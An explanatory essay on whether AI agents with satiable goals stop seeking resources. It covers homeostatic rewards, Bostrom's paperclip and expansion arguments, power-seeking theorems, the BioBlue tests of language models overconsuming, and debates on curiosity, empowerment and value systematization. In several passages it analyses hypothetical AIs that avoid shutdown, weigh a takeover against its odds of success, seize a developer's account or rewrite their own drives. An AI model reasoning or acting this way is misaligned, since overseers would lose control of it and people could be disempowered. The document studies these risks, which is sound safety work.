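Suppose one quantity has a set point of 10 and a current level of 4, and both *m* and *n* are 1. A meal of 6 earns a reward of 6. A meal of 9 overshoots to 13 and earns only 3, and a meal of 12 earns nothing, because it leaves the animal as far above the set point as it was below. Keramati and Gutkin prefer *n* to be larger than *m*, partly because food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal. If *n* is 4 and *m* is 2, the drive is the square of the distance, so going from 4 to 5 earns 11 and going from 9 to 10 earns 1.

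An agent at its set point gets zero reward per step, like the bored agent. It stays because leaving would reduce its total discounted reward. If it moves one unit away and comes back, it gets −1 and then +1, which is worth −0.01 with a discount factor of 0.99. Without discounting, the two rewards cancel, like the losses on Mittal and Gupta's hidden test. The total then depends only on where the agent starts and finishes, so it has no reason to prefer staying. Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that maximises its discounted reward also minimises its discounted deviations, and they show that an undiscounted agent could score just as well on a path that threatens its survival. Following Schmidhuber's advice against discounting would therefore remove this agent's reason to stay at its set point.

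A designer could instead pay the agent for every step it spends at the set point. But then each extra step of life would earn more, so the agent would have a reason to avoid being switched off. Under Keramati and Gutkin's formula, an agent at its set point can expect at most zero from the future, so it would lose nothing if somebody switched it off and its rewards simply stopped. (An animal does have something to lose, because dying takes its body far from its set points.)

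An agent whose goal is satisfied may still prepare for future needs. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment in which animals received ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. Their temperature dropped clearly on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day, the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal, so the cue alone was making them warm up. A simulated agent with the homeostatic reward learned the same response. The theory also predicts that animals could learn to press a lever for warmth when a cue signals cold. By the same reasoning, an agent that expects a hard winter has a reason to gather fuel in autumn, while it is still warm.

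### Thirty-two paperclips

In his paper on instrumental convergence, Bostrom describes an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it cannot be completely certain that it counted correctly or that every paperclip meets the specification, so it inspects them, and it can then check the inspection.

Suppose there is a one per cent chance that something is wrong, and each inspection halves the remaining risk. The first inspection raises the chance of success by half a percentage point, and the tenth raises it by about a thousandth of a point. The gain never reaches zero, so if inspecting has no downside, the agent will always inspect again and will acquire whatever equipment it needs to do so.

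Bostrom makes a similar argument about an agent that cares only about its home planet. It could use resources from the rest of the universe to build computers that work out how best to run the planet, and defences to protect it. He expects expansion to come to need very few resources, because a single self-copying spacecraft could start colonising much of the observable universe. Expansion could then be worthwhile even if each new star system added very little.

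Discounting would not necessarily stop it. Bostrom points out that if an agent plans to launch another probe in 100 million years, it discounts the resources the launch will use as well as those the probe will collect. If launching a probe is worthwhile today, a similar launch may still be worthwhile then. But this argument doesn't apply to the agent in the learning-speed model that discounted by one per cent a day, because for that agent even the first trip to a star isn't worthwhile.

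The paperclip argument depends on inspections having no downside for the agent, as Bostrom acknowledges. If each inspection is as bad for the agent as losing 0.01 percentage points of its chance of success, it should stop after six, because the seventh would add only 0.008 points. Bostrom also notes that agents without cheap technology may not find it worthwhile to acquire resources, and that a latecomer may find that its competitors already own everything.

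Vallstrom suggests in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* that advanced AIs may have no incentive to colonise whole galaxies, because extra resources bring diminishing benefits. This might explain why we see no sign of other civilisations. But AIs would still have an incentive to expand if the resources needed to do so fell even faster than the benefits, as Bostrom expects.

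The drawbacks of further inspection also have to matter to the agent. An agent that cares only about its 32 paperclips has no reason to avoid using up a city's electricity to inspect them, because it has no other use for the electricity and its goal doesn't include the harm to residents. A designer could add a small penalty for every action or unit of energy. Even a very small penalty would end the inspections quickly, provided the agent couldn't avoid it.

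### Double or nothing

The paperclip agent would consider the risk of losing what it has, even if its designers didn't build that in. If it tries to seize a power station and fails, somebody may dismantle it and its paperclips.

How much this risk matters depends on whether the agent's values are resource-satiable, in Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn's sense, or resource-hungry, meaning that extra resources keep adding value. Suppose three agents each have $500 and can take a gamble that is equally likely to double the money or lose it all. The satiable agent has the value function from Forethought's proposal, described earlier.

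| Value of *w* dollars | Keep $500 | Gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − e^(−0.01w) (satiable) | 0.993 | 0.500 | Keep |
| *w* (hungry) | 500 | 500 | Indifferent |
| *w*² (hungrier still) | 250,000 | 500,000 | Gamble |

The satiable agent has almost nothing left to gain, so it should refuse the gamble unless its chance of winning is above 99.3 per cent. The agent that values every dollar equally should accept at 51 per cent, then stake its winnings on the same gamble again. After ten rounds, it would have about a 0.12 per cent chance of having any money left, although its expected wealth would be 22 per cent higher.

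Refusing the gamble does not prove that an agent is satiable. The insatiable agent described earlier, which values every doubling of its resources equally, would also refuse, because losing everything would be infinitely bad for it. A satiable agent that is not yet satisfied might accept. If it has only $60, needs $100 and gets no value from a smaller amount, doubling its money is its best chance of reaching $100.

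Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, use the difference between satiable and insatiable values to argue for compromise. They imagine dividing the resources of a very rich future between humans and "super-beneficiaries", digital minds with stronger interests than any human's. For someone who wants the greatest total well-being, giving the digital minds 99.99 per cent would be about 99.99 per cent as good as giving them everything. From an ordinary human point of view, having the remaining 0.01 per cent might be at least 90 per cent as desirable as having everything. Both sides should therefore prefer this division to a fight in which either might win everything.

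People could make a similar deal with a satiable AI, but it would also want its share to be safe. If its $500 were in a bank with a 10 per cent chance of failing, it would want to reduce that risk.

| The agent's money | Expected value |
|---|---|
| $500 in one bank | 0.894 |
| $1,000 in one bank | 0.900 |
| $500 in each of two independent banks | 0.989 |
| $500 in each of three independent banks | 0.999 |

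The agent would gain almost nothing from another $500, but it would benefit from an account at another bank. The benefit of each extra account also shrinks quickly, so a few backups might be enough to satisfy the agent if each had even a small cost. However, if the main threat to its money is that people might take it, more accounts may not help, and the agent could do better by removing people's power to take it.

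Suppose the agent would have completely safe money and all it could use if a takeover succeeded, but would lose everything if it failed. With the original $500 in one bank, the agent should attempt the takeover if the chance of success is above 89.4 per cent. If people made the bank completely safe, the threshold would rise to 99.3 per cent. So an agent with satiable values is less dangerous if it can trust people to keep their side of the deal.

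### Settling for good enough

These examples involve particular goals. Some researchers have tried to prove something more general, that agents with most goals will tend to seek power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out the best-known of these theorems, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They measure the power of a situation *s* by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the goals it might have:

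Power(s) = [(1 − γ) / γ] · E[ V*(s) − R(s) ]

Here γ is the discount factor, V*(s) is the largest discounted total reward the agent can get starting from *s*, R(s) is the reward for *s* itself, and E is the average over possible goals.

For example, suppose a goal gives each place a random reward between 0 and 1. If the agent has been permanently switched off, only one place is available to it, and its power is 1/2. If it can move to any of three places and stay there, it will choose the best, and its power is 3/4. With nine places, its power is 9/10. Each extra place adds less power than the one before, whereas a tenth independent switch adds as much empowerment as the first.

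Turner and colleagues prove that if the options that follow one choice include a copy of the options that follow another, the first choice gives an agent at least as much power for most goals. "Most" here means at least half of the ways of shuffling the rewards among states. An agent that is switched off has no further options, so they conclude that most goals give an agent a reason to stay on.

A satisficer accepts any outcome above some threshold instead of looking for the best one. In a 2022 follow-up paper that Thorstad cites, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extend the result to many agents that do not maximise, including satisficers that choose at random among the options that are good enough.

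Suppose an agent has four possible outcomes, and it is off in one and on in the other three. If exactly one outcome is best, and each is equally likely to be it, a maximiser ends up off a quarter of the time. Now suppose two of the four outcomes are good enough for a satisficer. Three of the six possible pairs include being off, and in those cases the satisficer chooses to be off half the time, so it is off a quarter of the time overall, the same as the maximiser.

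The satisficer would behave differently if it always chose to be off when that was good enough. It would then be off half the time with two acceptable outcomes and three-quarters of the time with three. So a designer who wants a satisfied agent to stop needs both a threshold and a rule for choosing among acceptable outcomes.

Thorstad does not think the theorem supports the fear that AIs will disempower humanity. He grants that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To predict a catastrophe, we would need to show that AIs are likely to seek power regardless of how that affects people. The theorem is mainly about avoiding shutdown, and Turner and colleagues conjecture that the result extends to seizing resources.

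Thorstad also suggests replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a network of places the agent can never leave, where it does something harmless such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. Either we have found an easy way to make AIs harmless, or the number of places is a poor guide to what an agent will do. Thorstad thinks a sophisticated agent would see that the places in Dreamland are much the same.

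Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the goal it has, and shuffled versions of that goal may never have been likely. He values helping an old lady across the street and hates the idea of robbing her, and it would be odd to call him lucky that these values are not reversed. The objection also applies to satisficers, since designers would choose an easily satisfied goal deliberately rather than draw one at random. They might still fail to give the agent that goal. Thorstad expects capable systems with reasonable training to avoid the worst mistakes, but this prediction about training cannot be proved or disproved mathematically.

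Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. He argues that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but that we often cannot say which of two options gives an agent more of it without knowing what the agent wants. For example, a telescope and a fishing boat each make possible some things that the other doesn't. He thinks the idea predicts behaviour better when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, which would make almost anything possible.

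None of these objections refutes Bostrom's argument about the 32 paperclips, because it starts from one specific, modest goal and does not depend on how many other goals there are. But it does depend on the agent maximising its chance of success. A satisficer that needed only a 99 per cent chance could stop after making the paperclips, because its chance was already 99 per cent before any inspections.

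### Asking language models to stop

A designer might tell an AI how much of something to have. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested how well two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, follow such instructions over long runs. Each model did four tasks, with ten trials of 100 steps per task. At every step, the model received the current numbers and its latest reward as text, and replied with the amounts to consume or harvest.

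- In the sustainability task, it harvested food that grew back more slowly if it took too much.
- In the single-target task, it kept one randomly fluctuating quantity near a set point.
- In the two-target task, it did this for two independent quantities.
- In the balancing task, it divided a limited harvest between two goods, each of which brought diminishing returns.

Both models largely succeeded with one target. In the sustainability task, one model harvested less than it could have, and the other took too much but never used up the food. With two targets, both models often did well at first but then started to overconsume one of the quantities, and they usually did not recover.

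In GPT-4o mini's most extreme example, one quantity was already 287 above its target by step 28. At step 31, the model began to raise its consumption from 15 in increments of five, and it continued with a few interruptions until it was consuming 325 at step 99. The quantity finished 10,978 above target. In another trial, the model behaved correctly for about 40 steps, then added three or four units on most steps until the quantity was 227 above target. Pihlakas and Kuriakose write that the models also neglected the other quantity, although it stays within 12 units of its target in the three overconsumption examples they print.

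In the balancing task, Claude 3.5 Haiku began one trial with fairly even harvests. From step 11 on, it took ten units of the first good per step and none of the second, and it ended with totals of 1,076 and 154. Explicitly telling the models to balance the goods helped considerably, but not always. In one trial with this hint, GPT-4o mini started with five units of each good and was taking only the second by step 6.

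Pihlakas and Kuriakose set out to show how the models fail rather than to rank them, and they give no overall failure rates. We therefore cannot tell from the extreme examples how common such failures are. Both models date from 2024 and are much weaker than the best models of 2026.

The causes are uncertain, but Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may fall back on maximising a single quantity when they are confused, perhaps because developers combine different training scores in a simple sum. Ten units of one good and none of the other are then worth as much as five of each. If the value of each good were instead the square root of its amount, five of each would be worth about 4.5 in total, and ten of one about 3.2.

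BioBlue also suggests that the models may be imitating their own recent actions. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that language models do worse on long tasks when their own earlier output affects what they do next, and that making the models larger does not fix this, which gives the idea some support. Imitation fits the details of BioBlue well, since a text predictor would tend to continue a sequence like 15, 20, 25, but it may not explain why the models began to overconsume. Researchers could test it by giving a model a history of repeatedly consuming too little. If the model went on consuming too little, imitation would be a better explanation than a tendency to maximise.

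The language models only read their falling rewards as text. They had not been trained on a homeostatic reward, and the test did not update them. An agent that learned from such a reward would have a strong reason to stop, because under Keramati and Gutkin's formula with *m* and *n* equal to 1, adding 325 units to a quantity far above its set point would earn −325. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether a homeostatic reward would work, but they show that a model can understand a stated target, meet it for dozens of steps and then ignore it.

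A limit that the environment enforces is more dependable. The balancing task capped how much the models could harvest per step, and in the printed examples their harvests always total exactly ten, even after they had stopped balancing the two goods. In the two-target task, by contrast, GPT-4o mini could ask for 325 units and get them. A designer who needs an agent to stop at a certain amount should have the surrounding system refuse anything more, and check late in a long run as well as at the start. A more capable agent might still look for a way around the cap.

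## Cannell and Byrnes on curiosity and empowerment in brain-like AI

Most of the agents described so far maximise their reward by definition, so when the reward runs out they have nothing left to gain. But a person who learned to like money because it buys food still likes money after a good dinner. If advanced AI learns the way people do, it might keep desires it learned from a reward even after that reward fades.

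A brain-like AI is a system that learns during its lifetime from a built-in reward function, as many researchers think the human brain does. On this view, evolution supplied the reward function, which makes sugar pleasant and burns painful, and the rest of the brain learns from experience how to get sugar and avoid burns. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, thinks most of the reward function is in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and most of the learning happens in the cortex and a few other regions. He expects programmers to write the reward function of a brain-like AI by hand.

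Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, agrees with much of this view. But he and Byrnes disagree about what the human reward function contains, and have argued about it at length in posts and comments.

### Cannell's main drive

Cannell starts from the problem that *Montezuma's Revenge* posed for game-playing agents, which is that rewards are rare. External rewards are also rare in the real world, so a capable learner has to produce its own. He concludes that curiosity and empowerment are the simplest human drives and are nearly necessary for general intelligence. He also considers them completely unsafe without further drives or constraints.

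Cannell thinks hunger and thirst are satisfied too quickly to train a whole brain. A child who has just eaten lunch isn't hungry again until the afternoon, but keeps learning to talk in the meantime. If Cannell is right, this is a problem for anyone who hopes to build a satiable AI, because an agent learns too little from the most easily satisfied drives to become intelligent.

In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell argues that people's desires for knowledge, wealth, status and even fun come from empowerment. Curiosity is a means to empowerment, because an agent must be able to predict what its actions will do in order to steer the world. He expects intelligent agents to seek surprises first, then seek control, and finally use that control. His main exceptions are sexual attraction and the empathy that ties people to their families and allies.

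He acknowledges that in some data from Atari games and *Minecraft*, information gain fits human behaviour better than empowerment does, though he thinks the researchers' approximation of empowerment may explain this. The usual definition of empowerment also has loopholes. An agent in a text-only world could get nearly maximum empowerment from a command that repeats whatever it types, and a mirror would work almost as well in a three-dimensional world. Cannell would therefore measure the agent's influence on the state of the world instead of on its own observations. This might deal with the mirror, but not with the disk-writing agent described earlier, because a disk is part of the world.

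### Byrnes's many drives

Byrnes also expects the reward function of a brain-like AI to include a curiosity term, because reinforcement-learning agents already use one and it helps them learn. But he thinks curiosity makes them less safe. For example, a curious AI that found him in a burning house might be torn between rescuing him and finding out how people behave when they are on fire.

Byrnes does not think empowerment explains much about people, partly because nobody can calculate it from what is in front of them. Suppose someone leaving home wonders whether to take a set of lock picks. In a city, the picks might get them through a locked door, or get them arrested if the police search them. On a remote mountain, the picks are just extra weight. Whether the picks increase the person's options depends on where the person will be later that day. A baby faces the same problem, because it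 has no idea where it will be in ten years.

Byrnes thinks evolution gave animals many simpler drives instead, such as a fear of heights. We can call this fear an approximation to empowerment, since falling off a cliff leaves an animal with few options. But we can equally call it an approximation to reproductive success, so he doubts that the word "empowerment" adds anything. An approximation can also fail in a new setting. People sometimes pursue revenge even when it wrecks everything else they care about.

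Cannell replies that an agent only has to estimate its options from what it knows at the time. A newborn's estimate would concern simple things, like controlling its limbs, and would improve as it learned. This answers the objection that empowerment requires knowledge of the future, but doesn't show that the estimates would be good. In simulations by Gruaz and colleagues, agents that estimated empowerment from their own incomplete models usually stayed in the sink.

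The two also disagree about whether curiosity needs help to find a worthwhile subject. Byrnes points out that a curious AI could run Rule 110, a very simple program that produces endlessly complicated patterns, and study them forever. He would add a drive to pay attention to people. Cannell thinks empowerment would direct the AI towards the world without such a drive, because studying patterns in its head gives it no influence over anything else.

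Adding another drive does not necessarily make an AI safer. Byrnes imagines a developer who rewards an AI for curiosity and for increases in her bank balance. Cannell thinks this would end badly, because an AI more capable than its developer would do best to take control of the account, which would make her irrelevant. Byrnes agrees, but thinks there is a good chance somebody would try it.

### A cat and a dog at play

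Cannell has a young dog and a young cat that play a chasing game. The dog tries to tackle the cat, which runs or jumps to safety. If the dog catches the cat, it holds the cat down and teases it, and the humans often step in. At first, the cat was about as likely to attack as the dog was. Over time the cat learned that it nearly always lost at wrestling, but it still ambushes the dog when it can attack from a safe place or escape to one.

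Cannell thinks empowerment explains most of this. A cat pinned to the floor can do very little, so a cat that generally dislikes losing control will learn to run away. It does not need a separate instinct for every way of getting trapped. The dog gains control by holding the cat down. But the cat does not fully extend its claws, and neither animal bites as hard as it can. Cannell attributes this restraint to an animal version of empathy rather than to empowerment.

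Byrnes agrees that the animals learn much of their skill, but he concludes that their desire to play is innate. Play-fighting may make kittens better at real fighting as adults, but that benefit arrives too late for them to learn from experience that play is worthwhile, and they are unlikely to work this out by reasoning. As further evidence, he notes that each species has its own signals for play, such as the bow that dogs make, and that rats still play with each other after losing their cortex.

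Cannell answers that empowerment is useful because some benefits are distant. An animal that seeks control now will be better prepared for later needs, even if it cannot foresee them. He also thinks that small-brained mammals rely on their cortex less than people do, so the rats may tell us little about human drives.

Empowerment fits the change in the cat's tactics well, but it doesn't explain as well why the cat still plays with an opponent that usually wins. A cat that only wanted control could stay on top of a wardrobe. Evidence from one cat and one dog can't settle the question, and both explanations could be partly right.

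If Byrnes is right, a designer could leave out a drive to play, or make it wear off with age, without changing the AI's other drives. This would be much harder if Cannell is right, because the same desire for control would motivate play, learning and the pursuit of status.

### Empowering people instead

Cannell's main proposal for making such an AI safe is to reward it for increasing people's empowerment instead of its own. He cites an experiment by Franzmeyer and colleagues in which an assistant in a grid world increased another agent's options without knowing that agent's goal. When the assistant planned far enough ahead, it opened a door for the other agent and got out of the way. When it planned over a shorter period, it blocked the other agent's path to keep that agent out of a tunnel, where the agent would have had fewer options.

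Byrnes worries about a powerful AI that always wants people to have more options later. Spending savings leaves a person with fewer options, so this AI would never want people to spend anything, and it might even try to change them so that they did not want to.

Cannell suggests having the AI maximise people's power in a set year, such as 2048, so that it has no reason to care how they use that power in 2049. Byrnes accepts that this solves the problem he raised. A set year also gives the AI's goal an end, but until then the AI would still have a reason to acquire as much as possible on people's behalf.

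### What reward leaves behind

An agent can still desire something after the reward for it falls to zero, because the changes that training made to the agent's network do not disappear by themselves.

Suppose an agent receives a curiosity reward of 1 whenever it uses a telescope. After each use, training moves its estimate of a telescope's value a tenth of the way towards the reward, so the estimate settles close to 1. Once the agent has learned all it can from telescopes, the reward drops to zero. If training continues, the estimate falls to about 0.35 after ten more uses and below 0.1 after 22. But if the developers stop training and deploy the agent before the estimate falls, it stays close to 1, and the agent keeps favouring telescopes even though it has nothing left to learn from them.

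A high estimate like this is more like a habit than a desire. An agent that wanted telescopes for their own sake would make new plans to get them in situations it had never met in training. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), by the AI researcher Richard Ngo and two colleagues, suggests that training might produce such a desire because, all else equal, a system is more likely to learn goals that are more consistently correlated with reward. Many real tasks require resources, so training could repeatedly reinforce the goal of acquiring them. The paper compares this to the human desire for social approval, which evolved because approval was correlated with reproductive success.

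A fading reward might even strengthen this effect. An agent might learn a hundred subjects in turn, with its reward for each one fading as it gets bored. If it learned every subject faster when it had more computing power, it would have experienced computing power together with reward a hundred times. An agent with a lasting reward for studying one subject would have less reason to value anything more general.

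### Ngo's argument and the case against it

Ngo takes the argument further in *Value systematization*. He uses the term for the process by which an agent learns to represent its existing values as special cases of a simpler and broader value. Physicists did something similar with beliefs when they began treating Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Utilitarians do it with morality when they replace many intuitions with the single aim of maximising welfare.

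Ngo expects an advanced AI to learn values early in training that are closely connected to whatever earned it reward. Users generally approve of some of these values, such as honesty. They approve of others, such as curiosity and gaining access to more tools, only in some contexts. They would object to an AI stockpiling resources for itself, but might reward this behaviour by mistake. Ngo thinks the AI would mostly behave acceptably at this stage, because serious misbehaviour would conflict with many of its values. The danger is that it could merge curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling into one value, which he calls "gaining power over the world".

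The merged value would lack the limits of the values it came from. An agent can finish learning about frogs, but it is hard to see when it would have enough power over the world. It would also keep wanting power after its designers turned off the curiosity reward.

Ngo gives several reasons why this might not happen. An agent that judged the change by its current values might resist it, because it does not currently value power over the world. He expects early advanced AIs to be more conservative in this respect than people, because artificial networks have more capacity and more data than brains, and so less need to simplify. People do not systematise everything either. For example, they rarely feel any urge to find a single principle behind their tastes in food.

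Values can also become narrower. If an AI that values resources in general is trained further in settings where money is the only resource, valuing just money would earn it the same reward, so the broader value might disappear if the narrower one is simpler. Systematising could also have good results, for instance if an AI merged human morality and cooperation with other AIs into benevolence towards everyone. Ngo says there are no examples yet of AIs systematising even their beliefs at this level.

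There are also alternatives to his account. *What goals will AIs have?* lists wanting things that are useful for many tasks as only one of several hypotheses about a future AI. The AI might instead adopt the goals its developers intended, or a distorted version of them, or aim to score well on whatever its training measured.

Researchers could test part of the argument by training agents with a curiosity reward that fades, in tasks where extra computing power speeds up learning, and then turning the reward off. They could then offer the agents more computing power, in exchange for a small loss of reward, in a task that does not need it. If the agents refused, this would count against a lasting desire for computing power. If they accepted, it could still be a habit, so the researchers should also block the usual way of getting computing power and see whether the agents looked for another.

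### Investigating without curiosity

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks that a capable AI need not be curious at all. It would have to notice surprises and investigate them, but it could do this because the answers were likely to be useful. The book's online supplement makes the same case in If Anyone Builds It's *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, using a standard quantity called the value of information:

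value of information = expected result if the agent learns the answer before choosing − expected result if it chooses now

For example, suppose a prize of 100 points is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the agent may open only one. If it guesses, it can expect 50 points. If it first learns which box holds the prize, it gets 100, so the information is worth 50 points. If the prize is two points, the same information is worth one point. An agent rewarded for information gain would receive one bit in both cases.

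The value of information falls to zero once the agent knows where the prize is, so this motive fades too. But its strength depends on the agent's goal. An agent that always wants more of something has reason to keep investigating as long as it might find a better way to get it.

One objection is that curiosity can lead to discoveries that no calculation would have predicted, such as treasure buried under an odd patch of ground. *If Anyone Builds It* replies that an AI could learn from past cases which kinds of oddity tend to matter. It might always investigate strange noises, for example, but examine discoloured ground only when this took little effort. Human curiosity is also an imperfect guide. The mathematics of lightning often bores students, although it is far more useful than stories about Thor.

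Byrnes agrees that an agent can investigate without being curious. He has read extremely boring books because he needed them for something he wanted to do, even though he was more curious about almost anything else. But he thinks an AI probably needs a curiosity drive early in training to become capable, because at that stage it knows too little to judge what is worth finding out. He thinks developers could plausibly turn the drive off later without making the AI less capable.

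A reply to Soares's argument suggests that some machines might need very little curiosity, even in training. A kitten has to play because nobody can copy an adult cat's brain into it, but a robot cat could start with the trained network of an earlier robot and adjust to its own body within minutes.

Soares's account of what a capable mind needs is compatible with Ngo's account of what training might leave in it. *If Anyone Builds It* treats calculation as the most likely outcome for a superintelligence, but not a certain one. It says an AI rewarded early on for exploring might develop lasting desires related to information, though probably not ones that resemble human curiosity.

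### Removing or rewriting the drive

If Soares is right, an AI whose curiosity has been removed or has faded would still investigate. An AI that has to cure a disease needs to know how the disease works, and it may want a laboratory whether or not it enjoys learning. Developers who want to limit how much an AI investigates have to look at all its goals.

An agent can also stop investigating and still want just as many resources. If Anyone Builds It describes a superintelligence that wants to eat tasty cheesecake, does not mind repetition and has a billion galaxies to use. It might spend a million years and an entire galaxy trying every plausible kind. Once further experiments promised almost no improvement, it would turn all the remaining galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found.

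A capable AI might also be able to edit itself. It would judge any change by its goals at the time, so it would not necessarily keep a drive its designers had given it. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that an AI that started with a curiosity drive might replace it with a calculation, so that it could pursue its other goals without being distracted by useless puzzles. Whether it would do so depends on how much it values curiosity for its own sake. If satisfying its curiosity were its only goal, the AI would see replacing the drive as a loss.

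The same reasoning applies to boredom. Suppose an AI runs a waterworks, and its designers gave it a curiosity reward that fades so that it loses interest in each subject. If boredom makes it neglect dull but necessary inspections, it has a reason to remove the boredom. If it has also come to want knowledge for its own sake, as Ngo's argument suggests it might, it has a reason to keep its interest from fading while there is more to discover. The heating agent described earlier has no such reason to change its set point, because if it made itself want the room at 30 degrees, it would overheat a room it currently wants at 20.
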